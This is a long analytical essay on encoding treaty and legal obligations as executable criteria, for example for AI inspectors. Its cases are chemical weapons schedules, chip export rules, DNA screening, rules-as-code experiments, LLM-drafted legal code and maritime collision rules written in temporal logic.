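The standardising step answers the legal question of whether a schedule that gives one registry number for mustard gas also covers mustard gas made with an unusual isotope, which has a different number. The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Response to the Director-General's Request to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2016) recommends classifying chemicals by their parent structure, so that all isotopic and mirror-image forms belong to the same schedule as the parent. Otherwise, the board argued, a state could stockpile the variants and arguably stay within the law. The board also noted that reading the schedules by number has odd results: about 5% of the molecules in ordinary mustard gas contain a less common sulphur isotope, and a mixture of two listed agents has a number that appears on no schedule.

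Salts raised a similar question. According to a document on the website of KNCV, the Dutch chemical society, most board members wanted the Convention to treat a chemical and its salts alike, as drug laws do with morphine and morphine sulphate. A dissenting view was that this might need more data.

The board's reading fits the treaty's object and purpose much better than the literal one. But the board only advises, and its opinion is not an agreement between the parties. Merging the variants in software is therefore an interpretive choice, even if a good one, and a diplomat is unlikely to inspect that step.

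### What a match does not settle

Chlorine is on none of the schedules because it is needed to purify water and make plastics. It was also the first gas to kill soldiers on a large scale in the First World War, and OPCW investigators have attributed chlorine attacks in Syria to government forces. A program would correctly return "not listed" for a chlorine cylinder bound for such an attack, even though the cylinder would be a chemical weapon. Relabelling that output "permitted" would therefore be an encoding error. The program also needs a separate output for chemicals it could not identify, since a failed conversion produces no match either.

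Treating every listed chemical as forbidden is the opposite mistake. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* describes ChemCrow, an AI agent that plans chemical work. When someone asks it how to make a molecule, it checks the Convention's schedules and the Australia Group's list, and stops if it finds a match. Otherwise, it warns the user if the molecule closely resembles a listed one. Stopping too often is reasonable for a laboratory assistant, since the user loses only some time. An AI inspector with the same rule would accuse companies that use listed chemicals lawfully, such as shampoo manufacturers, of violating the Convention. The resemblance test helps detect close relatives of known agents, but it offers little protection against a simple industrial gas used as a weapon.

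### Chips and genetic sequences

Export-control lists often describe goods by technical parameters, which makes them a mixture of a list and a numeric threshold. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip fell under the rule if it exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Regulators calculated performance by multiplying operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

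312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit on processing performance was 4,800. Nvidia then designed a version for China, the A800, with the same processing performance but a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, below the other limit. The rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so the A800 was legal, and it was nearly as useful as the original. A year later the government dropped the data-rate test and added one for performance per unit of chip area. The revised rule also covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia sold for video games.

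Export controls also depend partly on purpose. American exporters need a licence even for unlisted goods if they know the buyer will use them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Companies that make DNA to order have a harder problem, because they don't agree on which sequences belong on the list. They ask who is buying and why, and compare each order with a database of "sequences of concern". Under a US government framework of April 2024, a sequence was at first of concern if it matched a regulated pathogen or toxin better than anything else, unless it also occurred in an unregulated organism. From October 2026 the definition was also to cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from. In May 2025 an executive order called for officials to revise or replace the framework.

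The definition based on organisms is easier to apply, but most genes of a dangerous bacterium have routine functions unrelated to disease, and some harmful genes come from organisms on no list. The definition based on function is closer to the harm. However, biologists do not know what many genes do, and "contribute to" is vague. In a 2025 comparison involving the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, several screening tools agreed on most of the sequences they were all tested on. The comparison covered baseline screening, where developers already share most of their assumptions, so it is weaker evidence of agreement about function. Moderate disagreement is tolerable because a company normally responds to a match by asking the customer more questions.

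### Research that also improves ordinary products

Drafters of AI agreements have combined several of these methods. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines artificial superintelligence by capability, as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, and a positive result would come too late. The draft therefore also restricts "dangerous AI activities", meaning those that substantially increase the risk of superintelligence, and specifies them in separate articles on training, chips and research.

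The treaty's definition presumes that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation aims to create superintelligence, so inspectors do not have to look for evidence of intent. Unlike the EU's presumption about powerful models, this one contains no provision for rebuttal. A company that broke the limit to improve weather forecasts would therefore also be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence.

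According to its notes, the draft covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent other methods that fall outside the definition. The drafters concede that this definition is possibly too broad and should not apply to spellcheckers. They also found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they measure the total computing capacity of a cluster.

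Research is the hardest part to define. The research restrictions that Scher and colleagues propose also cover work that would make the agreement harder to verify. They describe the restrictions as narrowly targeted, but in the annotated draft, "methods used to create frontier models" include model architectures, training algorithms and ways of selecting data. A better way to select data could make a translation app cheaper and a frontier model more capable. A chemical inspector can at least ask whether a factory holds more of a substance than it needs. That test doesn't work for a published algorithm, because it has no quantity and anyone who knows it can use it at any scale.

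A list of restricted topics would soon go out of date, so the annotated draft would let the head of the new agency change the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it, by majority vote if necessary. This is much faster than the negotiations that added novichoks to the chemical schedules. But a laboratory's lawful project could become a violation from one day to the next, so the agency would need to give the laboratory notice and time to stop before an AI inspector reported anything.

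### The cyber clause under three definitions

The invented clause "no party shall train an AI system for offensive cyber operations" could define the forbidden training in any of these ways:

- **Capability:** the resulting system can break into a well-defended network without human help.
- **Activity:** the training rewards the system for breaking into computers.
- **End use:** the party intends to use the system, or supply it to others, for attacks on computers without their owners' permission.

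The table applies each definition to three cases. Only the last is a clear breach of the clause as written.

| Case | Capability | Activity | End use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software company trains a general programming assistant that turns out to be very good at break-ins | breach | no breach | no breach |
| A security company rewards a model for breaking into clients' networks with their consent, and it becomes very good at this | breach | breach | no breach |
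| An intelligence agency trains a model only to write deceptive emails that steal foreign officials' passwords | no breach | no breach | breach |

The capability definition is fairly easy to test, but it would outlaw useful products such as the programming assistant, so governments with large software industries would probably refuse to sign. An inspector with access to training logs can apply the activity definition, but it misses developers who reach the same skill through general programming exercises or who describe the forbidden exercises as something else.

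The end-use definition gives the right answer in all three cases because it keeps the meaning of "for", but it is the hardest to verify. It also misses purposes formed after training. If a government trained a general model in March and decided in June to attack someone with it, the clause would allow the training because no forbidden purpose existed at the time.

The parties could borrow the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They would have to declare any training that met the capability or activity definition, but only its end use could make the training itself a breach. The security company would have to file a declaration but could continue its work. An AI inspector could report an undeclared run without deciding what it was for, but would need evidence such as orders or a list of targets before reporting an offensive purpose. The clause as written does not require declarations,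 so the parties would have to add that duty. If an inspector inferred it from the ban, it would be reporting breaches of a rule the parties had not accepted.

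## Writing law as executable code: what the experiments found

Checking a chemical against a schedule takes only a comparison. Most obligations also contain conditions and exceptions, and researchers have been trying to write these as executable code for at least forty years. The best-known early attempt is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), by Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London. They took the 1981 statute that sets out who is a British citizen and rewrote much of it in Prolog, a programming language built from facts and if-then rules. One of the rules goes roughly like this:

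a person is a British citizen if
the person was born in the United Kingdom, and
the birth took place after the Act came into force, and
at that time a parent was a British citizen or settled in the country

A user enters facts about someone and asks whether that person is a citizen. The program works backwards from the question through the rules until it reaches the facts, and it can list the rules it used.

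The Act also covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom, and presumes that they qualify "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog handles this well because it treats any statement it cannot prove as false, so the presumption holds until someone enters facts about the parents. Phrases such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse" were harder to handle. The rules could state what follows from good character, but a person still had to judge who had it.

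Governments later took up the idea as "rules as code", publishing or drafting legal rules in a form that computers can execute. A central text is *Cracking the Code* (2020), an OECD working paper by James Mohun and Alex Roberts. According to Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, they envisaged "a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself". Some supporters want officials to draft the legal text and the code together, so that each can improve the other.

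Law is usually turned into code after it is written. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for statutes, describes how French agencies do this. Their lawyers write a detailed specification of the statute in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute again. The programmers can therefore miss an interpretive choice made in the specification, and the lawyers can miss a mistake in the code.

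People in the movement disagree about how much law to encode. The OECD paper favours prescriptive rules that leave little discretion. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, in *Legislation as Code for New Zealand* (2021), argue that every rule in natural language involves interpretation. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter whom Diver quotes, wants computers to help people work with legislation and doubts that the aim should be to automate legal decisions. A program that reports treaty violations would go well beyond what Waddington wants.

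### From a clause to a program

*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) gives a clause short enough to encode in full: at traffic lights, drivers must not make a U-turn unless there is a "U-turn permitted" sign.

The coder begins by choosing basic terms, which are statements that the evidence can show to be true or false. Three are enough here: the car is at traffic lights, the car makes a U-turn, and a permitting sign is present. Even this step requires interpretation, because somebody has to decide how close to the lights a car must be to count as "at" them.

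The coder then joins the terms into conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Ordinary English often leaves the reach of these words unclear. For example, a duty to declare "clusters and data centres above 10 megawatts" may or may not cover a 5-megawatt cluster. Layman Allen and Charles Saxon, who studied the logic of legal drafting, found 48 possible readings of a provision only two sentences long. The U-turn clause avoids this problem, and its main rule is simply

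*R1*: at traffic lights → U-turn forbidden

The exception becomes a rule of its own:

*R2*: permitting sign → U-turn permitted

At traffic lights with a sign, both rules apply and contradict each other. The logic that Cristani and colleagues use yields no conclusion from such a conflict unless the coder ranks the rules, so the coder specifies that *R2* overrides *R1*. Writing exceptions separately keeps the code close to the legal text. If the legislature adds another exception, the coder can add another rule and leave the rest alone.

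The program also needs a default for missing evidence, for example when a traffic camera records the turn but a lorry blocks its view of the place where a sign would be.

| What the photograph shows | Verdict if an unproved sign counts as absent | Verdict if an unproved sign counts as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A permitting sign | no violation | no violation |
| No sign | violation | violation |
| A lorry in the way | violation | no verdict |

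The middle column follows Prolog's convention, which helped the abandoned babies but here makes the driver prove that there was a sign. The clause doesn't mention missing evidence, so whoever picks the default also decides who bears the burden of proof. An AI inspector that can return only "violation" or "no violation" would have to replace the third column's "no verdict" with one of those.

Finally, the sign has to be there when the driver turns. A program that consults the current inventory of road signs might excuse a driver because of a sign that workers put up a week later. The program also has to apply the version of the law in force on the day of the turn.

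### One drive, many ticket counts

A speed limit looks even easier to encode than the U-turn clause. It is a number, and speeding is usually a strict liability offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty state of mind (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability?*). In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how programmers would encode one. They used a sensor to record a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. One group was told to follow the letter of the law and another its intent, while a third received a more detailed specification that a lawyer had reviewed.

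The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit. Some of this variation was by design, because the groups of programmers had different instructions. But the programmers also had to decide whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or many. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), this question arises because an automated system can sample a car's speed continuously, which a police officer with a speed gun cannot do.

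Suppose three programs apply the same speed limit to the same accurate data from one drive. A sensor takes one reading a second, and the car exceeds the limit on ten stretches of a minute each. A program that treats each reading above the limit as an offence issues 600 tickets, and one that treats each stretch as an offence issues ten. The third counts only stretches on which the car went more than 5 miles an hour over the limit. There were two of these, so it issues two tickets.

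The same question would arise under a treaty that requires parties to declare large training runs. An undeclared 90-day run could count as one breach or as 90, and a party's reputation might depend on the answer. Tolerance for small excesses would matter too, as it did for the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the organisers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and she would agree only if she could build in a secret exemption for herself.

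### Three coders and a copyright law

Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021), in *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, studied three legally trained research assistants. The assistants encoded sections of the Australian Copyright Act in Turnip, a language with built-in symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

In the first week, the coders worked separately on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as fair use of a work for research or study. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on a list of basic terms. They then worked separately on three other sections, including the one that defines copyright. The researchers compared each pair of encodings with a program that calculated

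similarity = number of shared items / average number of items in the two encodings

They made this comparison separately for the basic terms and for the rules built from them. They repeated it after cleaning the code by standardising spelling and verb tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average similarity | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
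| Terms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is for the terms, which the coders had just agreed on. Cleaning alone raised the first week's figure about ninefold without changing anyone's understanding of copyright, so much of the original disagreement was about how to write names. Most of the legal reasoning is in the rules, and fewer than two in five of those matched even after the meeting and the cleaning. The two weeks also covered different sections, which may not have been equally hard to encode.

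Some of the remaining differences could affect a verdict. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use for research or study is fair. One coder wrote these as plain statements, although "shall" makes considering them a duty. Others were harmless. To exclude computer programs from a rule about renting out works, one coder put "not" into a single rule, while another wrote three rules, one of which overrode another.

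Whether a difference between coders matters can also depend on the rest of the code. One coder treated "research or study" as a single term, while another separated the two activities. An Australian court had considered them separately, which favours splitting them. Both versions give the same answer if the program only checks whether at least one applies, but they diverge once another rule treats research differently from study.

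### What similar code can show

*ICAIL 2021*, a blog post about the conference where Witt presented the experiment, praises the experiment's approach but argues that the similarity scores are weak evidence of how the coders interpreted the law. Nobody established whether the coders understood the sections in the same way before they wrote the code. Coders may write different code despite agreeing about the law, or similar code despite disagreeing. The rise in matching rules may also come partly from the matching terms inside them.

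Both problems appear in very short programs. The rule "if *A* or *B*, then *C*" behaves exactly like the two rules "if *A*, then *C*" and "if *B*, then *C*", but the two versions have no rule in common when compared as text. Suppose one program requires a declaration if a training run is large *and* uses covered chips, and another program has *or* instead of *and*. The programs differ by one word but give different answers in two of the four possible cases: a large run on other chips, and a small run on covered chips.

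A better measure would be how often both programs reach the same verdict on the same cases. The post recommends going further by choosing an interpretation first, writing down how the program should behave under it, and testing the code against that description. This would separate the coders' skill from their views of the law. Witt and colleagues ran some preliminary tests based on court decisions but left thorough testing for later work.

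The choice of test cases then matters, because two programs could give the same answer on a thousand ordinary training runs and differ on the one that starts a diplomatic dispute. The parties to a treaty could negotiate the test cases, including some borderline ones, and require any inspector's program to pass them. They would still have to agree on the answers to the borderline cases, which they may have avoided doing when they chose the treaty's wording.

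### Errors in the clear parts of a law

Programs that agree with each other can all be wrong. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) checked for correctness by giving 15 teams the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team built a web page that asked users about their debts and told them whether the excerpt applied.

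The excerpt lists three kinds of debt that bankruptcy normally doesn't cancel: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, family support such as child maintenance, and certain education debts. Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, but only two of the 15 web pages handled this correctly. Some stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan never found out whether bankruptcy could cancel it. Several teams believed that fraudsters could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was what the text said.

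These were encoding errors in the part of the law that supporters of rules as code consider suitable for computers. Adding a law student did not solve the problem. One of the six mixed teams succeeded, as did one of the nine teams without a lawyer, but these are too few teams to show whether lawyers generally help. The law students usually understood the excerpt but gave their partners vague outlines and flowcharts, and half took no part in testing. The law student on the successful mixed team learned how the program worked and wrote instructions that were close to code.

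The excerpt also contains a vague exception. Bankruptcy can cancel an education debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", which American courts judge by two competing tests. None of the nine computer science teams recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six copied it into a question and left users to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception.

All six mixed teams recognised the difficulty. One told users to consult a lawyer, and the other five wrote tests stricter than the ones judges apply, because sharp limits are easier to encode. For example, under the main judicial test, judges decide whether a debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living. Many of the law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it.

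The exception therefore became narrower when lawyers helped encode it. If coders similarly narrowed an exception for "defensive research" in an AI treaty, the criterion would count some permitted research as a violation, even if nobody on the coding team wanted a stricter treaty.

Escher and colleagues also asked participants how they would use their tools. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six law students would put them on a public website for legal advice. Fifteen computer scientists, but no law students, said court clerks could use them to decide real cases. The participants were mostly students and had at most five hours for the whole session, so a well-funded treaty organisation should do better. It would still need people who can recognise the errors, because most of these programmers were confident in tools that gave wrong advice.

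Cristani and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding from their own experiment that legal coding is a reliable process. Fourteen people each encoded seven Italian legal texts, with an average error rate of 6%. The work took about four seconds a character, or two hours a page. At that speed, one person could encode the roughly 436,000 characters of the Italian Criminal Code in about 484 hours, or 12 working weeks, not counting the encoding of test cases.

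The low error rate is partly due to the study's design. The researchers trained about 30 people and kept only those who encoded a trial text and a trial case correctly. The coders could also discuss and correct their work before the tests, and the same group encoded both the laws and the test cases. Cristani and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate would rise if different people encoded the laws and the cases.

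People also had to make some of the hardest legal judgements in the test cases. In one case, Mario poisons his abusive brother Alberto with arsenic, and the program has to determine the sentence. Premeditation leads to life imprisonment, so a coder added a rule that there is premeditation if Mario buys arsenic and poisons Alberto. The coder had already decided the difficult question, and the program only had to match the answer to a punishment. Another participant thought the years of abuse amounted to provocation, a mitigating circumstance that this encoding left out.

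### Code written by language models

Language models can now write the first draft of such programs. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt to encode Article 6 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lists the grounds on which organisations may process personal data. The researchers used one fixed prompt to have a customised version of ChatGPT-5 find related provisions, combine them into a detailed rule, restate that rule in if-then form and write it as a Prolog program. They then converted the program to PROLEG, a language based on Prolog that lawyers can follow more easily. In a demonstration, the final version gave the correct result that a financial institution could not rely on a customer's consent after the customer had withdrawn it.

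Before that, legal experts had reviewed the model's rules and found mistakes that triggered no error message, because a program can run even when its legal content is wrong. For example, under the GDPR, one factor in judging whether people consent freely is whether a company refuses to serve them unless they agree to unnecessary data processing. The model turned this factor into a conclusive test, under which such consent is never free. It also added a condition about an "EU legal mandate" that is not in the provision.

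One of the experts' objections is debatable. The model limited a person's "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, while the experts thought that property might also count. But the GDPR's preamble refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person, so a lawyer could defend the model's narrower reading. A reviewer who corrects such a passage replaces one interpretation with another. The study covers only one article and one model, and it gives no accuracy rate. In the study, repeating the same prompt sometimes produced a different list of related provisions.

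*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) also automates the review. Its system translates each provision into code that specifies when the provision applies, what counts as compliance, and how it affects other provisions. It also writes a checklist of questions about the facts. A verifier scores the code and the checklist on five criteria, and the system revises them up to ten times. For each case, the system expands the checklist with questions about who did what, when and where, and follows the answers through a decision tree.

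In a Korean case, an agency gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but did not publish details of the arrangement until October 2021. A language model that judged the case directly found no violation because the agency had published the details. But Korean law requires that people be able to look up this information at any time, and the checklist's question about when it was published revealed the 16-month gap.

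Kim and colleagues tested the system on the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and Korea's privacy law. Its F1 scores were 3.1 to 12.3 points higher than those of competing methods. For a program that reports violations, the score is

*F1* = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of reported violations that are real and *R* is the share of real violations that the program reports. On US telemarketing rules and tax law, the system improved accuracy by only 1.3 and 1.4 points.

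F1 weights the two kinds of error equally. A program with *P* = 0.9 and *R* = 0.6 scores 0.72, and so does one with *P* = 0.6 and *R* = 0.9. But one in ten of the first program's accusations is false, compared with four in ten of the second's. Treaty parties would probably not tolerate that many false accusations, even though the second program catches more violations, so they would need to see both *P* and *R*.

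The results suggest that explicit questions help a model identify conditions it would otherwise miss. They are weaker evidence about disputed terms, because the tests need one correct answer for each case. The scoring system also discourages vagueness, because one of the verifier's five criteria favours concrete conditions with a yes-or-no answer. This works well for a deadline of 30 days, but if the text uses a term like "offensive" or "reasonable", the system can score higher by choosing a precise meaning, whether or not the parties would accept it.

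## Worked example: the rules for avoiding collisions at sea

The Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, known as the COLREGs, dates from 1972 and has been in force since July 1977. It suits encoding because it governs movements that radar and radio trackers can record. Engineers building crewless ships also need it in a form a computer can apply. But some of its requirements are vague, such as acting "in ample time" and with "good seamanship". *Exploration of COLREG-relevant parameters from historical AIS-data* (Hagen, Knutsen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rules were left "purposely vague" because their drafters trusted sailors to interpret them.

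*International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a handbook from the US ocean and weather agency NOAA, contains the full text of the rules. When two engine-driven ships in sight of each other risk colliding, their duties depend on how they meet. If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way. If they meet head-on, both must turn to starboard. A ship that overtakes another must keep clear of it.

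The give-way vessel, which must keep clear, has to take "early and substantial action". The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed, which makes its movements predictable. It may manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is clearly failing to act, and must do so once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

The COLREGs also specify what to assume when evidence is missing, which the coder had to decide for the U-turn clause. If there is any doubt about whether a risk of collision exists, the crew must assume that it does.

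### From duties to formulas

Ordinary logic has no notion of time. Temporal logic adds operators for it: **G** *p* means that *p* is true at every future moment, **F** *p* means that it is true at some future moment, and *p* **U** *q* means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true. Metric temporal logic adds time limits. The rule "whenever the alarm sounds, someone must answer within two minutes" becomes

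**G**(alarm → **F**[0, 120 s] answer)

Kreutzmann, Wolter and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Navigation by Formalizing Navigation Rules*, had already applied a logic of space and time to navigation rules in 2013. In 2021, Krasowski and Althoff, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*, used metric temporal logic to write six formulas for engine-driven ships. Their crossing rule for the give-way vessel, with their time limits filled in, amounts to

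**G**(*S* → (**F**[0, 120 s] *T* and **F**[60 s, 180 s] not *C*))

Here *C* means that the ships are in a crossing situation, *S* that one is beginning and will last at least a minute, and *T* that the give-way vessel has turned at least 20 degrees to starboard. The give-way vessel must make this turn within two minutes, and the crossing situation must be over at some moment between one and three minutes after it began.

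*C* itself has three parts: the other ship is to starboard, it is heading towards the left, and a collision is possible. For the last part, navigators often use the closest point of approach (CPA), where the ships will be nearest if neither changes course or speed, and the time left until then (TCPA). Krasowski and Althoff avoided the CPA because it requires a threshold for how close is too close. They drew a circle around each ship and tested whether the circles would touch if both ships carried on as before. A collision counts as possible if they would, and if

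relative speed × 420 s ≥ distance between the ships

Two ships travelling at 15 knots on courses at right angles first meet this condition when they are about 4,500 metres apart. The published formula reverses the inequality, which would classify distant ships as dangerous and close ones as safe. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's explanation and example are correct, but a program copied from the formula would contain the same error.

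The treaty specifies one angle, defining overtaking as approaching another ship from more than 22.5 degrees behind that ship's beam (the direction straight out to its side). Krasowski and Althoff had to choose most of the other numbers, drawing on the regulations and expert knowledge.

| Wording of the treaty | Test in the 2021 formulas |
|---|---|
| "risk of collision" | the circles would touch within 7 minutes |
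| "early" action | a turn within 2 minutes of the start of the encounter |
| "substantial" action | a turn of at least 20 degrees |
| "keep her course and speed" | a turn of less than 10 degrees |
| "ahead or nearly ahead" | within 5 degrees of straight ahead |
| "safe speed" | anything from 0 to 20 metres a second (39 knots) |

### Omissions and gaps

The formulas draw on Rules 4, 6, 8(d), 11 and 13 to 17. Krasowski and Althoff assumed deep water, good visibility and no marked channels, so they excluded the rules for fog and narrow channels. They also left out the priorities between types of vessel, such as fishing boats and sailing ships, but thought these would be easy to add. They omitted the stand-on vessel's last-minute manoeuvre because it depends heavily on the situation and the treaty contains too little detail about it. Rule 8(a), which contains the words "ample time" and "good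 seamanship", is not encoded, although the time limits in the crossing formula serve a similar purpose.

The encoding also changed some of the duties. The stand-on formula checks only the ship's course, so a stand-on vessel that halved its speed would pass. A give-way vessel that slowed down to let the other ship by, as Rule 8 allows, would usually fail, because the crossing formula requires a turn.

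The geometric conditions also leave a gap. The head-on formula applies only if the other ship is within 5 degrees of straight ahead and its course is within 5 degrees of exactly opposite. The crossing formulas apply only if the other ship is more than 5 degrees to one side. Suppose two equally fast ships are about to collide on courses 8 degrees from opposite. Each has the other 4 degrees off its bow, too close to straight ahead for the crossing formulas, and their courses are too far from opposite for the head-on formula. None of the formulas that require a manoeuvre applies, although most sailors would call these courses "nearly reciprocal", the treaty's test for a head-on meeting. Only the general formula for safe distance would flag the ships, five minutes before the collision.

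### Running the formulas on recorded traffic

Krasowski and Althoff tested the formulas on 1,298 vessels in three areas off the US coast, using radio position reports from January 2019. The vessels complied with each formula in 98 to 100% of cases, and on average 98% of them obeyed all six.

This is weak evidence that the formulas match the law. Every ship that never meets a crossing vessel satisfies a rule of the form "if a crossing begins, then turn", and ships on the open sea can usually stay far apart. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) found only 49 critical encounters in a month of the same kind of data. The 2021 formulas would still have flagged about 26 of the 1,298 ships as violators. Some of those ships may have been avoiding a vessel without a transmitter, which would not appear in the data.

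The 2024 paper gives better evidence that the formulas are useful. Krasowski and Althoff trained simulated ships by trial and error and restricted some of them to manoeuvres that satisfied a revised set of formulas. In constructed emergencies, these ships never collided and never broke a formula. Ships that were only rewarded for following the rules collided in 2.85% of tests. The method guarantees compliance with the formulas, but not with any part of the rules that the formulas fail to capture.

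The tests also involved only two ships at a time, because the regulations can impose conflicting duties when there are more. For example, a ship being overtaken must hold its course, but it must also give way to a third ship crossing from starboard. Whatever the crew does can then count as a breach under the formulas.

### Later versions disagree

Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, dispute part of the 2024 version. Krasowski and Althoff gave the stand-on rule the lowest priority, reasoning that the other ship may change course and make the stand-on vessel the give-way vessel. But under Rule 13(d), an overtaking ship must keep clear until it is "finally past and clear", even if it later looks like a crossing ship. The 2024 priority therefore looks like an encoding error for overtaking, not just a different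 interpretation.

Pedersen and colleagues, who work for the Norwegian ship-certification company DNV, also replace the test for safe speed. Their upper limit has the form

*v* = *v*max / (1 + *a*(1 − visibility) + *b*(1 − traffic) + *c*(1 − shore))

where each condition scores from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). This is closer to Rule 6, which lists visibility and traffic density among the factors a crew must consider. But the encoder still chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. For a 20-knot ship in thick fog and otherwise perfect conditions, the limit is 10 knots if *a* is 1 and 5 knots if *a* is 3.

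*Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) widens the front sector from 5 to 10 degrees on each side. Both values are common in the literature, but the treaty doesn't specify either. The paper also widens the limit on opposite courses to 10 degrees, which moves the gap to courses between 10 and 20 degrees from opposite.

Their main improvement is to account for uncertainty. Waves and imperfect predictions make it impossible to know exactly where another ship will be, so their monitor calculates a range of scores for each rule, from the least to the most favourable position. If the range for "risk of collision" includes both yes and no, the risk is in doubt, and under the treaty crews must treat that kind of doubt as a risk.

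An encoder's choices can also carry over into later systems. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) trains ship controllers with formulas whose angles come from the 2021 paper, where they were chosen for one experiment.

### How long is "ample time"?

Suppose two ships are sailing at 15 knots on courses at right angles. They are about 4.3 nautical miles apart and will pass half a nautical mile from each other in 12 minutes. If *r* is the position of one ship relative to the other and *w* is its relative velocity, a program can calculate both figures:

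TCPA = −(*r* · *w*) / |*w*|²

distance at CPA = |*r* + *w* × TCPA|

The give-way vessel has not yet changed course or speed. The table shows what three encodings would report. The first two are invented and treat any predicted pass within one nautical mile as a risk of collision.

| Encoding | Verdict at 12 minutes |
|---|---|
| Act at least 15 minutes before the CPA | breach |
| Act at least 10 minutes before the CPA | no breach |
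| The 2021 formulas | no breach, and none later if both ships hold their course and speed |

If the crew turns a minute later, the first encoding still reports a breach and the second reports full compliance, although both use the same accurate data. The 2021 formulas never require a turn, because circles around ordinary ships would not touch at half a nautical mile.

Both time limits are defensible readings of "ample time". A loaded tanker takes a long time to turn, so 15 minutes is reasonable on the open sea. A ferry in a busy strait may meet another ship every few minutes, and turning 15 minutes ahead for each of them would create new conflicts. Rule 8 requires ample time only "if the circumstances of the case admit", which suggests that no single number was intended. For this phrase, Pedersen and colleagues require a minimum distance that grows with the ship's speed, rather than a number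 of minutes.

Hagen and colleagues instead looked for the number in what sailors do. They collected encounters off Norway in which the give-way vessel took evasive action, and measured the TCPA when it began. Rule 2 of the treaty gives this approach some support by referring to "the ordinary practice of seamen". The type of encounter and the amount of nearby land most strongly influenced how ships behaved, which also counts against a single limit.

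Their data can show when careful crews usually act, but are poor evidence of when action becomes too late. They excluded encounters lasting less than five minutes, because these might not meet the requirement for early action, and encounters in which the give-way vessel did nothing. A limit set at the average would put roughly half of the crews whose behaviour defined it in violation.

### Safe distance and overtaking on the road

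Road traffic shows which parts of this difficulty are peculiar to the sea. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy", but used temporal logic to formalize them after a legal study. The monitor that Krasowski and Althoff adapted for ships came from Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. A safe following distance is easier to define for cars than a safe passing distance is for ships, because engineers can derive it from braking:

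*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *u*²/2*b*

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *t* its reaction time and *a* its braking rate, while *u* and *b* are the speed and braking rate of the car in front. If both cars travel at 30 metres a second and brake equally hard, a one-second reaction requires a gap of 30 metres. If the follower brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the car in front at 8, the gap rises to about 49 metres. The encoder still has to choose these values, but can measure them on a test track. Overtaking is less clear-cut, because although lanes make it easy to express the sequence of pulling out, passing and returning, German law also requires the overtaking car to be substantially faster, which is as vague as "ample time". At sea, the treaty uses a fixed angle to determine which vessel is overtaking.

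### Seamanship and immediate danger

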